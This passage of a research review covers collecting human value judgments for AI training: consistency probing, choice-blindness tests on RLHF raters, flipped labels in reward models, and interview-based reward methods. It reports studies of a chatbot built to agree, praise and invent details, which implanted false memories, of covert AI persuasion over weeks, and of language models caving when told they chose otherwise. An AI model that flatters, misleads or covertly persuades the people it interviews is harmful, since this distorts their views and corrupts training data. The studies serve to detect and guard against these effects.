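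Participants accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time, but those who accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%, perhaps partly because they were tired. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 for making a choice without the rule, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. An interviewer should therefore raise only a few contradictions per session.

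Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, to measure how readily people accept any rule. One such opposite rule chooses C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Participants accepted the opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When their choices broke an opposite rule they had accepted, they were more likely to drop the rule than to change their choices.

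*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) later reanalysed the data and found clear evidence for only two of the six rules that people were more willing to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was the rule about A, B and C. Under the other, someone who picks A from three options should still pick A when one of the other two is no longer available. A second test of this rule, with 451 people online, found the same pattern but a smaller effect. For the other four rules, the data can't show whether there was such a difference. Only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite of one of them, for example, so there were very few cases to compare.

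| Experiment | Conflicts in which people changed their choices | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 46.0% | 1.9% of pairs that were already consistent |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory, six rules | 47% | 20% with the opposite rules |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online, one rule | 31% | 31% with the opposite rule |
| Bayle and colleagues, online, one rule | 21% | 7% with the opposite rule |

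Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment tested only one rule, which was harder to grasp. It requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken a complicated rule, even if someone shows them. This is a reason for interviewers asking about values to raise contradictions that participants can understand quickly.

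### Uncovering a preference or creating one

A revised answer is better evidence of what the participant values if it corrects a slip, but the original answer may be more honest if the participant revised only to look consistent.

Benjamin and colleagues favor the revised answers because they assume that people get closer to their real preferences when they have thought more and made fewer errors. The most common reason students gave for revising a choice, at 45.7%, was that their first answer had been a mistake. Only about 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, although people who want to please an experimenter may not admit it. Benjamin and colleagues also describe an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which participants could revise some of 25 risky choices without anyone mentioning a conflict. Consistency still rose from 0.676 to 0.761 on an index with a maximum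 of 1, so people correct some inconsistencies without being confronted.

But another 38.4% of the reasons for revising were that answering all the questions had changed what the student wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret this as students coming to understand their preferences better. It could equally mean that the experiment had helped create those preferences. A preference formed during an interview may still be worth training on, but the developer should know that the participant didn't have it beforehand.

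Open discussion makes it harder to tell whether people changed their minds on reflection or were steered by the interviewer. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon talked with business executives for about half an hour about rules of rational choice that they had broken. Most of their choices were consistent with the rules either from the start or after the discussion, but later researchers worried that he had unintentionally steered them. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against one such rule, and many continued to break it. Humphrey and Kruse confirmed this result in 2024 with a much larger sample. An AI interviewer that discusses a contradiction at length is closer to MacCrimmon's method than to written arguments, and could steer people in the same way.

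*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that people often make inconsistent choices intentionally. The researchers suspected that the absurd opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had made the standard rules look more attractive, so they left the opposite rules out. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let participants reconsider all of their choices, including the consistent ones. Acceptance of the standard rules ranged from about 40% to more than 80%. Of the violations that the researchers could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

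The researchers deliberately included questions where people might have a reason to choose the gamble that looks worse. In one question, both gambles paid €30 with a probability of 20%, but the first paid €9 with a probability of 42%, compared with 38% for the second. A single random number decided both payouts, and for a fifth of the numbers, the first gamble paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on €30 in this way might sensibly take the second. In an earlier experiment with a similar question, 42% of people did.

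The 70% figure also has a weakness. The researchers counted a violation as intentional if the participant kept the choices that broke the rule and did not accept the rule in the end. This would include a participant who rejected the rule at the start and then clicked through the revision screen without thinking because they were tired.

The two experiments also used different conflicts. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked questions on which people often break the rules, while Herweg and colleagues picked questions on which people may have a good reason to break them. The share of mistakes depends heavily on that choice, so we can't predict from either experiment how many contradictions in an interview about values will be mistakes. Mistakes may be less common there than in the experiments with gambles, because two moral cases nearly always differ in some way that a participant could care about.

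### Checking whether a revision lasts

Students changed only 1.9% of their consistent pairs when asked to reconsider them, so people evidently don't change an answer just because someone asks about it. However, this check can't rule out pressure to appear consistent, because a student who feels that pressure will also leave a consistent pair alone. The opposite rules are a more informative check, since people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in 20% of those conflicts. This suggests that some revisions come from confusion or deference. As another check, Benjamin and colleagues propose asking participants later whether they would like to change a revised answer back.

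Retesting gives some support to the revised answers. Students' final choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices, whereas revisions made only to tidy up their answers might have led to opposite choices in the two sessions. Part of this small improvement may have come from a shift towards the riskier option, which revisions tended to favour. If more people choose the same option in both sessions, agreement rises even without stable individual preferences. Some of the effect also wore off between sessions, as students began the second with more inconsistencies than they'd had at the end of the first, though fewer than at the very beginning.

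For interviews about values, a developer could use a more direct test in which the interviewer asks the original question again a few weeks later, without mentioning the revision. If the question is a choice between two answers, the participant will repeat either the original choice or the revised one. If 70 out of 100 participants repeat the revised choice, the developer can train on a soft label of 0.7 for that choice.

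The developer should also leave a random sample of contradictions unprobed and repeat those questions later, to measure how many people change an unstable answer without probing. If answers change much more often after probing, the interview has had a lasting influence, which could be a correction or a new opinion. If answers change equally often with and without probing, but those revised during the interview match the later ones, the interviewer has probably found what the participants would usually have chosen without probing.

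When an annotator keeps both answers and explains the difference, the interviewer can test the explanation straight away. For example, the annotator might say that the nursing student has to retake the exam within weeks, while the learner driver can wait. The interviewer can then describe a driver who will lose a job offer without a licence by the end of the month, and see whether the annotator now prefers the plan.

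## Invented reasons and the interviewer's influence

An annotator who chooses a revision plan for one user and comfort for another may explain that only the first user has a deadline. This explanation helps a developer only if the deadline influenced the choice. People often give plausible reasons that had little to do with their decision, usually without realising it. An interviewer can make this worse, because participants may adopt a reason, or even an opinion, that a question suggested.

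### Defending an answer they had rejected

In a choice-blindness experiment, a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected, to see whether they notice. When people chose between two faces, they missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with the kind of rating used for RLHF.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each picked the better answer in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a new page with a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for an explanation. Four times per person, this was the answer they had just rejected. The other answer was no longer on the screen, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read.

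They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Language models then sorted the explanations by which answer each one described, and Wu checked the results.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer gave |
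| Reasons that fit the answer they had rejected | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Something too vague to tell | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Participants clearly made up reasons in only 21% of the swaps. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". People whose reasons fitted their real choice may have written from memory without rereading the page, so those reasons could be genuine. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine more never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore overstates how many people the swap fooled.

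The experiment is still evidence against relying on clicks to learn what people want. Someone who defends the opposite answer a few seconds later probably had no firm preference, yet their click looks like any other. It is also evidence against relying on stated reasons, because if a person can explain either choice, the developer can't tell which one they meant. Explanations that followed unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a detailed explanation doesn't guarantee a real preference.

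A developer can run the same test on a small sample of ratings and tell participants about it afterwards, as Wu did. In ordinary transcripts, the developer can check whether each reason refers to something that only the chosen answer contains. Keeping both answers on the screen would probably also help. Wu notes that professional rating platforms often do this, but did not test whether it reduces the problem.

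### Flipped labels in a reward model

Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 training pairs and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. Wu then trained two models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Swapping the answers in about 16% of the training pairs halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for chosen and rejected answers. Halving the larger model's gap required swapping about 33%.

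Developers usually track accuracy instead, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels, and by 4.5 points when 30% were flipped.

The Bradley–Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.20. After someone flips a random 16% of the labels, the share recorded for A is

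0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.77,

and the gap that fits the labels is only about 1.2. But A still scores higher, and will do so as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it hardly changes.

A smaller gap is not harmful in itself, since halving every gap would leave the ranking of answers the same. However, the rankings changed too. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about which answer was better in 11% of test pairs. With 30% flipped, it disagreed in 20%. (Two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.)

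In a further test, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random answer. At 50% they were no better than random, as expected, since the labels then contained no information. Even so, the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

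Wu swapped the answers only after participants had clicked, so the clicks were recorded correctly. These results don't mean that 16% of real labels are wrong, let alone 91%. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on just 56.1% of pairs, but people can disagree without either being mistaken.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu argues that people are also most susceptible to a swap when the choice is close, but the evidence for this comes from language models, not from the 50 participants.

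Bad labels make a model's scores depend more on answer length. In the smaller model, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. Statistical comparisons with a model trained on clean labels reliably detected 20% corruption from a single training run, and 10% from five runs. Developers rarely have labels they know to be clean, but as a rough substitute they could use repeated items that annotators answered the same way each time.

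Replacing annotators with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between answers and explain their choice, then told them they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Some models seem to have relied on their written reasons to catch the error. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only its choice, without an explanation. The typical model gave in 91.4% of the time when the experimenter instead openly disagreed, saying the other answer was much better and asking it to reconsider. The fifteen did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might be harder to sway.

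### Reasons as guesses

The idea that people guess at their own reasons goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In its best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked.

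In another study, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who had read the description, 86% said it had made the passage more moving, although both versions had the same emotional impact on average. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups apparently relied on a general idea of what makes writing moving rather than on anything they had observed in themselves.

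On this account, people report a cause correctly when it is both noticeable and plausible. An annotator can probably say that they marked an answer down for getting a date wrong, but not that they favoured another because it came second. A developer who wants to know whether order matters should test this by swapping the answers, since asking annotators is unlikely to help.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their studies didn't show people could never be accurate about their own reasons. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misjudge what introspection is supposed to reveal. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which Newell and Shanks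 argue that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. Interviewers can therefore expect some of the reasons people give to be accurate, but they need a way to tell which.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report a thought while it has their attention, and they can often recall it just afterwards. If they are asked about a motive they never considered, they have to infer an answer instead of remembering one. General questions at the end of a session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", also encourage guessing.

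In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people gave their reason for each card they sorted, and the reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But those participants were looking for a rule and probably had one in mind, while someone comparing two replies to a grieving user may not have one. Fitting the choice also isn't enough to show that a reason is genuine, since Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted a choice they hadn't made.

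This is a reason to have annotators think aloud while they compare the answers, and then ask them about particular moments. "What went through your mind when you reached the timetable?" is less likely to prompt an invented reason than "Why do you prefer plans?" Wu's page asked for reasons after the choice, when one answer had already disappeared. Even a good think-aloud transcript leaves things out, so an annotator who never mentions honesty may still care about it.

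A developer can also test a stated reason by changing what it refers to, which is how Nisbett and Wilson found that people were wrong about their reasons. If an annotator says they chose the revision plan for its weekly timetable, the developer can later show them the same pair with the timetable removed. An annotator who still chooses the plan probably had a different or additional reason. This test takes only one more rating and doesn't depend on how well the annotator explains themselves.

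### Choices that change when people explain them

Thinking about reasons can also change the preference itself. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) reports two studies of this. In one, 49 students judged brands of strawberry jam, and those who analysed why they felt the way they did agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. In the other, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons, and those who rated every feature of every course, made choices that matched expert opinion less well. The researchers suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating many features makes the options seem more alike. An interviewer who takes participants through a long checklist of values might have the same effect.

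Expert opinion is a questionable standard, because people can reasonably prefer a different jam from the experts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore asked people how happy they were with their own choices. They offered 43 students a free poster: a Monet, a Van Gogh or one of three humorous ones. Beforehand, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies. Of the students who wrote about their studies, 20 out of 21 took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 14 out of 22 of those who gave reasons. When the researchers phoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters on average.

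Wilson and colleagues think people focus on qualities that are easy to put into words, whether or not those qualities mattered to them before. Once they stop thinking about their reasons, their original feeling returns. If this also happens in interviews about AI answers, a participant may sincerely explain a choice they would not make a month later.

This supports recording the choice before asking for reasons, as in the interviews about the nursing question. For some purposes, Wu recommends almost the opposite, having annotators state their criteria before they commit to an answer. That might stop people from inventing criteria afterwards, but in the poster experiment, people who gave reasons first liked their choices less. A developer can test whether explaining first changes the choices by randomly assigning half of the annotators to explain first and half to choose first. If the two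 groups choose differently, asking the question again later can show which group's choices last.

Preferences about jam and posters may be a poor guide to moral judgments, which people are more used to defending. An earlier study that Wilson and colleagues cite found that analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. The risk is probably greatest when annotators judge unfamiliar subjects.

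### Leading questions and praise

The clearest evidence that an AI interviewer can distort what it records comes from a memory experiment. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then took a memory test immediately, while the others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

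Participants got these questions in a survey form, from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed the language model to agree with participants and reinforce their answers. When someone said there was a camera, the model told them they were correct, added invented details about the car and praised their attention.

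| Before the memory test | False memories on the five misleading points | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and praised | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey form alone doubled the number of false memories, so leading questions can cause them even without AI. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the form. The chatbot that confirmed wrong answers produced more than either, and a week later its participants were still more confident in their false memories than people who had answered no misleading questions. Confidence in true memories didn't differ between the groups.

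The researchers built this chatbot to mislead people. No developer would do that on purpose, but a language model may agree with participants and compliment them unless its instructions forbid it. Developers can tell the AI interviewer to acknowledge answers without judging them, and have people check a sample of transcripts for suggestions and praise. The difference between the two chatbots supports these precautions, although the experiment concerned facts in a video, and values may be harder or easier to shift.

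An AI interviewer can also mislead people by getting their earlier answers wrong. Wu describes research in which people who had unknowingly defended a swapped face went on to prefer it in later choices, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. If an AI interviewer tells a participant that they chose the comforting reply when they chose the plan, the participant may not object and could start to believe it. The program should therefore insert earlier answers word for word from its records rather than rely on the language model to recall them. This matters most when the interviewer asks about an apparent contradiction, because a false reminder could create the contradiction.

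Some participants say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that chatbots can reduce this problem, presumably because people worry less about being judged by a machine. But people may also defer to an AI model that seems to understand them. In the paper's own study, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and then spent two hours looking at what an AI model had inferred about their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet the model's estimates matched the participants' questionnaire answers only moderately, and it tended to overestimate how much they valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

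One sign of such deference is that people agree with opposite suggestions. A developer could ask half the participants whether comfort should usually come first and the other half whether practical help should. If most people in both groups say yes, many are just agreeing with the question.

### How far a conversation can move opinion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured what happens when a chatbot does try to change people's minds. They gave 3,160 American voters an AI model to use for everyday tasks. For some, the model argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified model for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The rest used the unmodified model and ended with a conversation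 about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert arguments were rare and brief. Four in ten participants never encountered one, and the sentences about basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

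The covert chatbot's small effect should not reassure developers, because an interview gives a biased interviewer what the chatbot lacked, a long conversation on a chosen topic. An interviewer is not told to persuade, though, and a smaller test in the same project more closely resembles an interview with a slightly biased interviewer. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced or a rosier picture of it. The rosier version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A participant who repeats an opinion after a few weeks may therefore be repeating a view that came from the interviewer.

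Asking participants whether the interviewer seemed biased will catch only the obvious cases. People rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on whether it was trying to persuade them when it did so openly than when it chatted about autumn. When it persuaded covertly, their ratings differed by only 0.13 standard deviations from those for the unmodified model.

A more dependable check is to randomly assign participants to an interview or an unrelated conversation and compare the groups' average answers afterwards. The developer can also compare two AI interviewers with different instructions or underlying models. These checks need many participants. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a shift of d standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/d² people per group. That is about 120 for an effect as large as the open conversation's, 570 for one as large as the slanted social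 media chat's, and 1,600 for a shift of 0.1. With groups of about 30, as in most of GATE's comparisons, only shifts of about 0.7 standard deviations or more would show up reliably.

An AI interviewer may have less influence if it says less. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. But after coaching, human experts could match an AI model that was limited to human speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI models' advantage came from supplying more information faster. An AI interviewer that asks short questions and offers no arguments would lose most of that advantage, though this experiment did not test interviewers.

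Conversations can also affect how sure people are. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which an AI model tried to strengthen or weaken people's views. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they could raise it. A developer who uses stated confidence for soft labels should record it before the interview starts, because the labels may otherwise partly measure doubts that the interview created.

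### Answers written by a chatbot

Some participants may paste the interviewer's question into a chatbot and submit its reply. The developer would then be training an AI model on another model's account of human values. Raters can use chatbots too, but the temptation is greater in interviews because writing an answer takes more effort than clicking on one.

The usual quality measures could make the problem worse. Chatbots write long, fluent and detailed answers, while more than a third of the explanations in Wu's swap trials were too vague to tie to either AI answer. A developer who kept only detailed explanations would discard many written by real people and keep those written by chatbots. Checking for consistency wouldn't help much either, since a chatbot often gives similar answers when asked the same question twice.

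As precautions, Wu required participants to have an approval rate of at least 95% from earlier studies, and the website blocked copying and pasting, looked for signs of automated responses, and rejected text that was too short, too repetitive or not in English. The paper does not report how many chatbot-written answers these measures stopped. Blocking copying and pasting slows cheating, but a participant can still retype a chatbot's reply from another screen, and that reply would easily pass the checks on length and repetition.

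Long answers that appear all at once or without corrections can be signs that a participant used a chatbot, as can unusual phrases that several participants share. These are only grounds for suspicion, because some people draft their answers elsewhere and others write in clichés. A developer could test its detection methods by paying one small group to answer with a chatbot's help and another to answer without it, under supervision, and counting how many people in each group the methods flag. Live spoken interviews with a sample of participants would make copying harder and let the developer check whether the views they express aloud resemble their written ones.

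## Turning interviews into a training signal

Even if a participant answers honestly, the interview transcript can't train an AI model directly. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes, and a transcript holds only what one person said about a few cases. Researchers have tried or proposed four ways to turn transcripts into scores. A language model can read the transcript and score answers. Developers can turn the transcript into statements of value and rank them, or they can use it to write a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model can also imitate the participant and rate pairs of answers, and those ratings then train an ordinary reward model.

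It helps to follow one invented reply through all four. An interviewer has described the user who failed a nursing exam for the second time and asked whether the AI model should offer a revision plan. The participant says:

"Not on the same day. When my sister failed, I gave her a timetable that evening, and she thought I was saying she hadn't worked hard enough. I'd let her be upset first. Unless the next exam is really soon, then you have to get on with it."

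The participant puts comfort first, explains that a plan can sound like blame, and makes an exception for a close deadline.

### Giving the transcript to a language model

A verbal reward model keeps the most of what the participant said. The program gives a language model the whole transcript and a candidate answer, and asks whether the participant would approve of the answer. The model can therefore use details such as the sister, the fear of sounding critical and the deadline.

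Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built such a system and tested it on a simple computer game. A blue character picks apples on a grid divided into four orchards. It owns one of them, and three grey characters own the others. Each participant taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour, in five steps:

1. The program sorts a large pool of recorded games into clusters of similar behaviour and picks the recording closest to the centre of each cluster, so that a few examples cover many kinds of behaviour.
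2. The participant writes a few sentences about each example, explaining whether the blue character acted respectfully.
3. A language model guesses what the participant is going by, such as whether the character stays in its own orchard, and suggests other things they could consider, such as whether it picks up garbage.
4. The participant corrects the guess and says whether the suggestions matter. If this changes their view, they can go back and explain the examples again.
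5. The model judges a second pool of recordings, and the program asks the participant about the one the model is least sure of.

The program measures how unsure the model is with

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|,

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to "respectful" and p₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a U of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The participant explains the recording with the highest U, the program adds the explanation to the prompt, and the process can repeat until every U is below a chosen threshold. After that, a new recording gets a reward of 1 if p₁ is larger than p₀, and 0 otherwise.

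In the nursing example, the model might assign a 95% probability to the participant disapproving of a timetable on the day of the results, which gives a U of 0.1. If the next exam is in three weeks, the probability might be only 55%, because "really soon" is vague, so the program would ask the participant about that case. But U measures the model's uncertainty, not the participant's. If the model misreads "let her be upset" as advice to say very little and assigns that reading a high probability, U will be low and the program won't ask. Adding a few randomly chosen cases would give the participant a chance to correct such mistakes. The reward also treats a p₁ of 0.55 and a p₁ of 0.99 alike, so it loses the strength of the preference, just as a click does.

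Blair and colleagues ran a second study on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, harming different people either way. After the dialogue, each participant in both studies labelled 50 cases. The researchers used 30 of these to train small neural networks for comparison and tested every method on the other 20.

| Method | Apple game, 21 people (balanced accuracy) | Driving dilemmas, 9 people (accuracy) |
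|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on cases the participant called respectful and its accuracy on cases they called disrespectful. A model that always gives the more common label therefore scores 50%.

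Scores were 9 points higher with the reflective dialogue in the first study and 12 points higher in the second, though with nine people the second gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27. It's less clear that reflection caused the gains. The model without reflective dialogue received only the comments that participants had made before they saw the guesses, according to *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the paper. That model had less text to learn from, and any additional comments might have helped.

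The order of the steps also favoured the dialogue, because participants labelled the test cases after talking to the system, and several said its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. A model given the conversation should predict these later labels better, even if the new idea came from the system. Going back to explain the examples again can't account for much of the gain, because only 7 of the 21 participants did so in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second.

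For the driving dilemmas, the participants' own labels predicted their choices 14 points better than the dialogue did. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would have taken about 7 minutes to collect, compared with an average of 18 minutes for the dialogue. This doesn't show that labels contain more information than conversations, because the methods used different learners. The network received each dilemma as 26 numbers describing who was at risk, which made the task much easier. A network trained on pictures of the dilemmas reached only 67%. The verbal reward model ran on GPT-3.5, which is very old by 2026 standards, although the earlier version of the paper names GPT-4 Turbo for the guesses. A fairer test would give one current model the labels, the conversation or both. It would also need a broader group of people, since all 30 came from one university and their average age was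 about 24.

In a long interview, the model also has to find the few sentences that matter for each answer. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested this with artificial profiles based on real answers to an international values survey. Each profile contained about 200 statements about a person's values and four about their preferred writing style. The best models picked the answer that suited the person less than 75% of the time when given the full profile, but more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant statements. The 99% is partly a result of how the test was built, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly from the relevant statements alone. Still, the same models did much worse when they had to find those statements among the others. When values and style favored different answers, the models tended to choose by style.

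Judges may also reward general quality rather than fit with the person. In an experiment reported in *APM* (2026), a language model rated how well answers were personalised, although the models writing them knew nothing about the user. The larger of two models still scored 16% to 30% higher. Giving the judge a user profile reduced the problem but did not remove it. For the nursing question, a judge might therefore approve of an eloquent revision plan even though the participant argued against one in the interview. A developer could first have a model pick out the relevant passages of the transcript, then ask it to judge the answer on those alone.

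### Linking values into a moral graph

A developer can also condense each transcript into a short statement that other people can read and compare with their own. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value by what someone pays attention to when choosing, as long as it matters to them for its own sake. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, being open is only a practical requirement, but looking for a place that allows an intimate conversation shows what they care about.

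The researchers had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If they gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect. If they got stuck, it asked about a time when they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. According to the paper, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

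For the invented participant, the card might read "Comfort before plans" and list "signs that the person is ready to think about next steps" and "words that could sound like blame". It would not mention the sister. It might also omit the deadline, because the interviewer leaves out considerations that are only a means to something else, and the participant cares about the date only because it affects the chance of passing. The graph could keep the exception if it has a separate context for urgent situations.

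To rank the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which someone moves from one value to another. In the nursing example, a person who always hands out plans might realise that nobody can use a plan until they feel understood. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

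The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, the formula Google developed for ranking web pages. It gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. Suppose there are only three values, with one arrow from "give a plan" to "comfort first" and another from "comfort first" to "ask what they need". Counting arrows would produce a tie between "comfort first" and "ask what they need", since each receives one. With the usual settings, PageRank gives "give a plan" about 0.18, "comfort first" 0.34 and "ask what they need" 0.47. This assumes that if asking is wiser than comforting, and comforting is wiser than planning, then asking is also wiser than planning. The experiments on contradictions showed that people's judgments don't always follow this pattern.

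Participants liked the process, which took about 15 minutes. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report on the same project, adds that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. But people can also like an interview that steers them. GPT-4 had instructions to make each story look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that its biases could have influenced the votes. A developer could check for this, as with leading questions, by showing half the participants a story in which the person moves the other way.

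Participants also saw a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are so broad that they fit almost anything, which would make them less useful for choosing between two particular answers.

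The researchers didn't train a model on the graph. They suggest identifying the context of each conversation, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and having people or a language model rate how well an answer follows that value. They also suggest creating an answer for each value and marking the one for the higher-ranked value as preferred. The Meaning Alignment Institute later released a model, *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), but trained it on artificial conversations and used a language model to work out what to attend to in each. The model is therefore not evidence of whether the 500 interviews would have improved an AI model's behaviour.

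### Writing criteria from people's reasons

Rubrics are easier to fit into current training because developers already use them to score answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected rubrics for OpenAI from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to +10 (it should do this). They could also write their own criteria. Participants got no follow-up questions, so the study was closer to a survey with room for comments than to an interview, but the same scoring would work for criteria taken from interview transcripts.

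After removing unclear or irrelevant criteria, the researchers had about 15,000 for 986 prompts. They published one version that keeps all of these, including conflicting ones, and a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

to the answer's score. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Dividing by the highest score any answer could get makes prompts comparable.

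A developer might turn the invented reply into four criteria, with ratings from the participant.

| Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|
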